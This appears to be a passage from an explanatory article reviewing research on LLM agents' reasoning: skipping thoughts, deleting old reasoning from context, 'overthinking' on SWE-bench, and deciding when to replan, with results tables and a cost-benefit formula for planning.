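On three benchmarks, the agent acted without reasoning first at more than half of its turns, with no noticeable loss in performance. On DeepSearch, however, it still reasoned at almost every turn and saved tokens mainly by writing less each time, perhaps because each search result contains new information that the agent has to interpret.

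There is a limit to how much reasoning the agent can drop. With one variant of the training, the agent's reasoning on WebShop fell to 124 tokens per attempt and its success rate fell to 46%. On ScienceWorld, the agent trained with the same variant used only 609 tokens and still succeeded 73% of the time. Cheng and colleagues did not include an agent trained to act without any reasoning, so we don't know how much the remaining thoughts contribute. Training seems necessary to reduce reasoning, because telling the untrained model that it could skip thoughts hardly reduced its reasoning on any benchmark.

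In one ScienceWorld run, the trained agent had to make violet paint. It reasoned at length about mixing red and blue, then tried to pick up the red paint. The command failed, with a message to pour the liquid instead of picking it up. The agent thought again and poured the red paint into a glass cup. Without further reasoning, it poured in the blue paint, mixed the two and completed the task. Unlike the agent with the knife, it started thinking again as soon as a command failed, though it also got a much more helpful message than "Nothing happens."

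### Deleting reasoning the agent has already used

Old reasoning also takes up space in the context. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, deleted it while DeepSeek V4 Flash worked on long coding, office, security and web tasks. The agent still reasoned before new actions, and its past actions and observations stayed in the context, so the experiment tested the value of keeping old reasoning. In the shorter locked-file runs, old reasoning had added little to fresh reasoning.

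The main method splits the reasoning from each step into paragraphs, uses a smaller model to measure how predictable each paragraph is, and deletes the most predictable 80%. A test on 80 tasks compared this method with random deletion.

| Old reasoning deleted | Input tokens saved | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 62.7 |
| Random 5% | 53.7% | 68.0 |
| Random 10% | 60.5% | 67.6 |
| Random 20% | 44.0% | 67.6 |
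| Random 40% | 51.2% | 67.6 |
| All | 63.6% | 71.8 |
| Most predictable 80% of paragraphs | 17.0% | 73.8 |

The savings came mainly from the agent taking a different, shorter course, since deleting 5% of the reasoning cannot by itself halve the input. A small change can alter the next tool call, its result and everything that follows, which Wang and colleagues call trajectory amplification. Some of the variation may be chance, because the agent chose its words partly at random and two runs of the same task could differ even without any deletion. Repeated runs would be needed to separate the two effects.

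Across all 260 tasks, the main method raised the average score from 69.9 to 71.8, but the entire gain came from security tasks, where scores rose from 47.8 to 70.7. Scores fell from 77.0 to 70.6 for code, from 81.8 to 77.6 for office work, and from 72.1 to 69.9 for web tasks.

In further tests on an office task stopped partway through, deleting all of the agent's reasoning except the latest left the score unchanged at 0.872. Deleting only the latest reasoning lowered the score to 0.760, and deleting all of it lowered the score to 0.675. Once the agent had saved the relevant code in a file, deleting its reasoning no longer affected the score, though the agent wrote more than twice as much new reasoning.

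Observations can also take the place of reasoning. When the agent could still see an error message, it went straight to fixing the code in all nine trials, but when the researchers hid the message, it ran another command and got the same error again in all nine. An agent can therefore forget a conclusion more safely if it has recorded the result somewhere it can still read.

### Overthinking

More reasoning can also take the place of finding something out. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, define overthinking in agents as relying too much on internal reasoning instead of getting or using feedback from the environment. They looked for three signs of it in about 4,000 attempts to fix real software problems from SWE-bench Verified:

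- The agent keeps planning but makes little progress.
- After an error, it issues several dependent actions at once without waiting for results.
- It ends the task because it predicts an outcome that it hasn't checked.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each attempt and scored it from 0 to 10, without being told whether the fix had worked. Four experts also scored 20 of the attempts, and their scores agreed well with the model's.

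Models with higher scores fixed fewer problems. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 percentage points lower among ordinary ones. Reasoning models scored higher on average (3.5 versus 2.2).

It would be easy to conclude that thinking less would make these agents better, but the results for OpenAI's o1 point the other way.

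| Setting of o1 | Overthinking score | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 2.77 | 21.0% |
| High reasoning effort | 2.43 | 29.1% |
| High effort, with built-in function calling | 1.05 | 47.7% |

With more reasoning, o1 scored slightly lower for overthinking and fixed more problems, so the score does not measure how much the model thinks. The largest change came from letting the model call tools in the format it was trained to use, which could have reduced overthinking, prevented formatting errors, or both.

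The correlation could also have other causes. Smaller models scored higher for overthinking, and they are generally worse at fixing software. An agent may also start making elaborate plans because it is failing. The judge's input left out the final result but included the errors along the way.

Comparing attempts by the same model rules out differences between models as an explanation. Cuadron and colleagues had o1 try each problem twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score. This raised the success rate from 21.0% to 27.3%, and choosing from three attempts raised it to 30.3%. The score therefore helps pick the better attempt. This doesn't show that overthinking caused the worse one to fail, because giving up early or ignoring an error would be a bad sign whatever the reason.

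Some individual cases come closer to showing that thinking caused the failure. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes tasks in which an agent took the right action without thinking but failed with thinking switched on. In one, it did a calculation in its reasoning instead of running code, and got it wrong. In another, it rewrote a search query to confirm an existing assumption. In a third, it concluded that an online document was inaccessible and never searched for it. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often thinking has this effect.

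### Deciding when to think again

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe the decision as a comparison of costs and benefits. A new plan is worthwhile if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(c_t, p_{\text{new}}) - V(c_t, p_{\text{old}})\right] > C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}.$$

Here $V(c_t, p)$ is the agent's expected reward from context $c_t$ if it follows plan $p$. The first two costs are the computation and the delay. The third is the harm from changing plans too often, for example when an agent keeps switching between subgoals and retracing its steps. A plan tends to lose value as the agent acts and its surroundings change, especially after a surprising observation.

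In one study, Llama 3.3 70B did better when it planned every few steps than when it planned at every step or never. This held in Crafter, a simple survival game, and in a search through a network that the agent could see only in part. Neither environment changed until the agent moved, so the delay from planning did no harm. A moving robot would have more reason to plan rarely, because its surroundings can change while it plans.

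These experiments suggest that an agent can take a step without new reasoning if an earlier plan already determines the step and the latest observation is roughly what the plan assumed. The facts the step depends on must also still be in the context or in a file the agent can read. How much damage a mistake could do also matters. Opening the wrong product page in WebShop wastes a turn or two, but a purchase is final, so it makes sense to think before buying even if the choice seems obvious.

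It is harder for an agent to recognise that these conditions no longer hold. RACE's test requires the later actions from a finished attempt, so the trained agent cannot use it while working and has to judge from the context alone.

Uncertainty about the next action may be a sign that an agent should reason first. Qi measured how evenly the model's probability was spread over the available functions before it reasoned. This measure barely predicted whether reasoning would help, and no rule based on it did better than always allowing 32 tokens of reasoning. DART has the model draft several actions without thinking, then reason only if the drafts disagree. When Cheng and colleagues adapted it to agents, it reduced Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning by 25 to 36% on three of the four benchmarks, with similar success rates. The drafts take extra computation.

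Neither method can detect a mistake the model makes with high confidence. After a file's lock changed, Qwen3-8B tended to favour the old state, so several drafts might well have contained the same wrong command. The agent with the knife could likewise have proposed the same useless command every time.

The agent can detect some of these mistakes from the environment's responses. When it makes a plan, it could note what it expects to observe after each step and think again if something else happens. In the kitchen, "Nothing happens." would have triggered new reasoning after the first failed attempt to clean the knife. This check would miss failures with no visible sign, such as choosing a product whose page looks right but which lacks a required feature. Requiring a new thought after a fixed number of steps would catch some of those failures, but would also add some unnecessary thinking.
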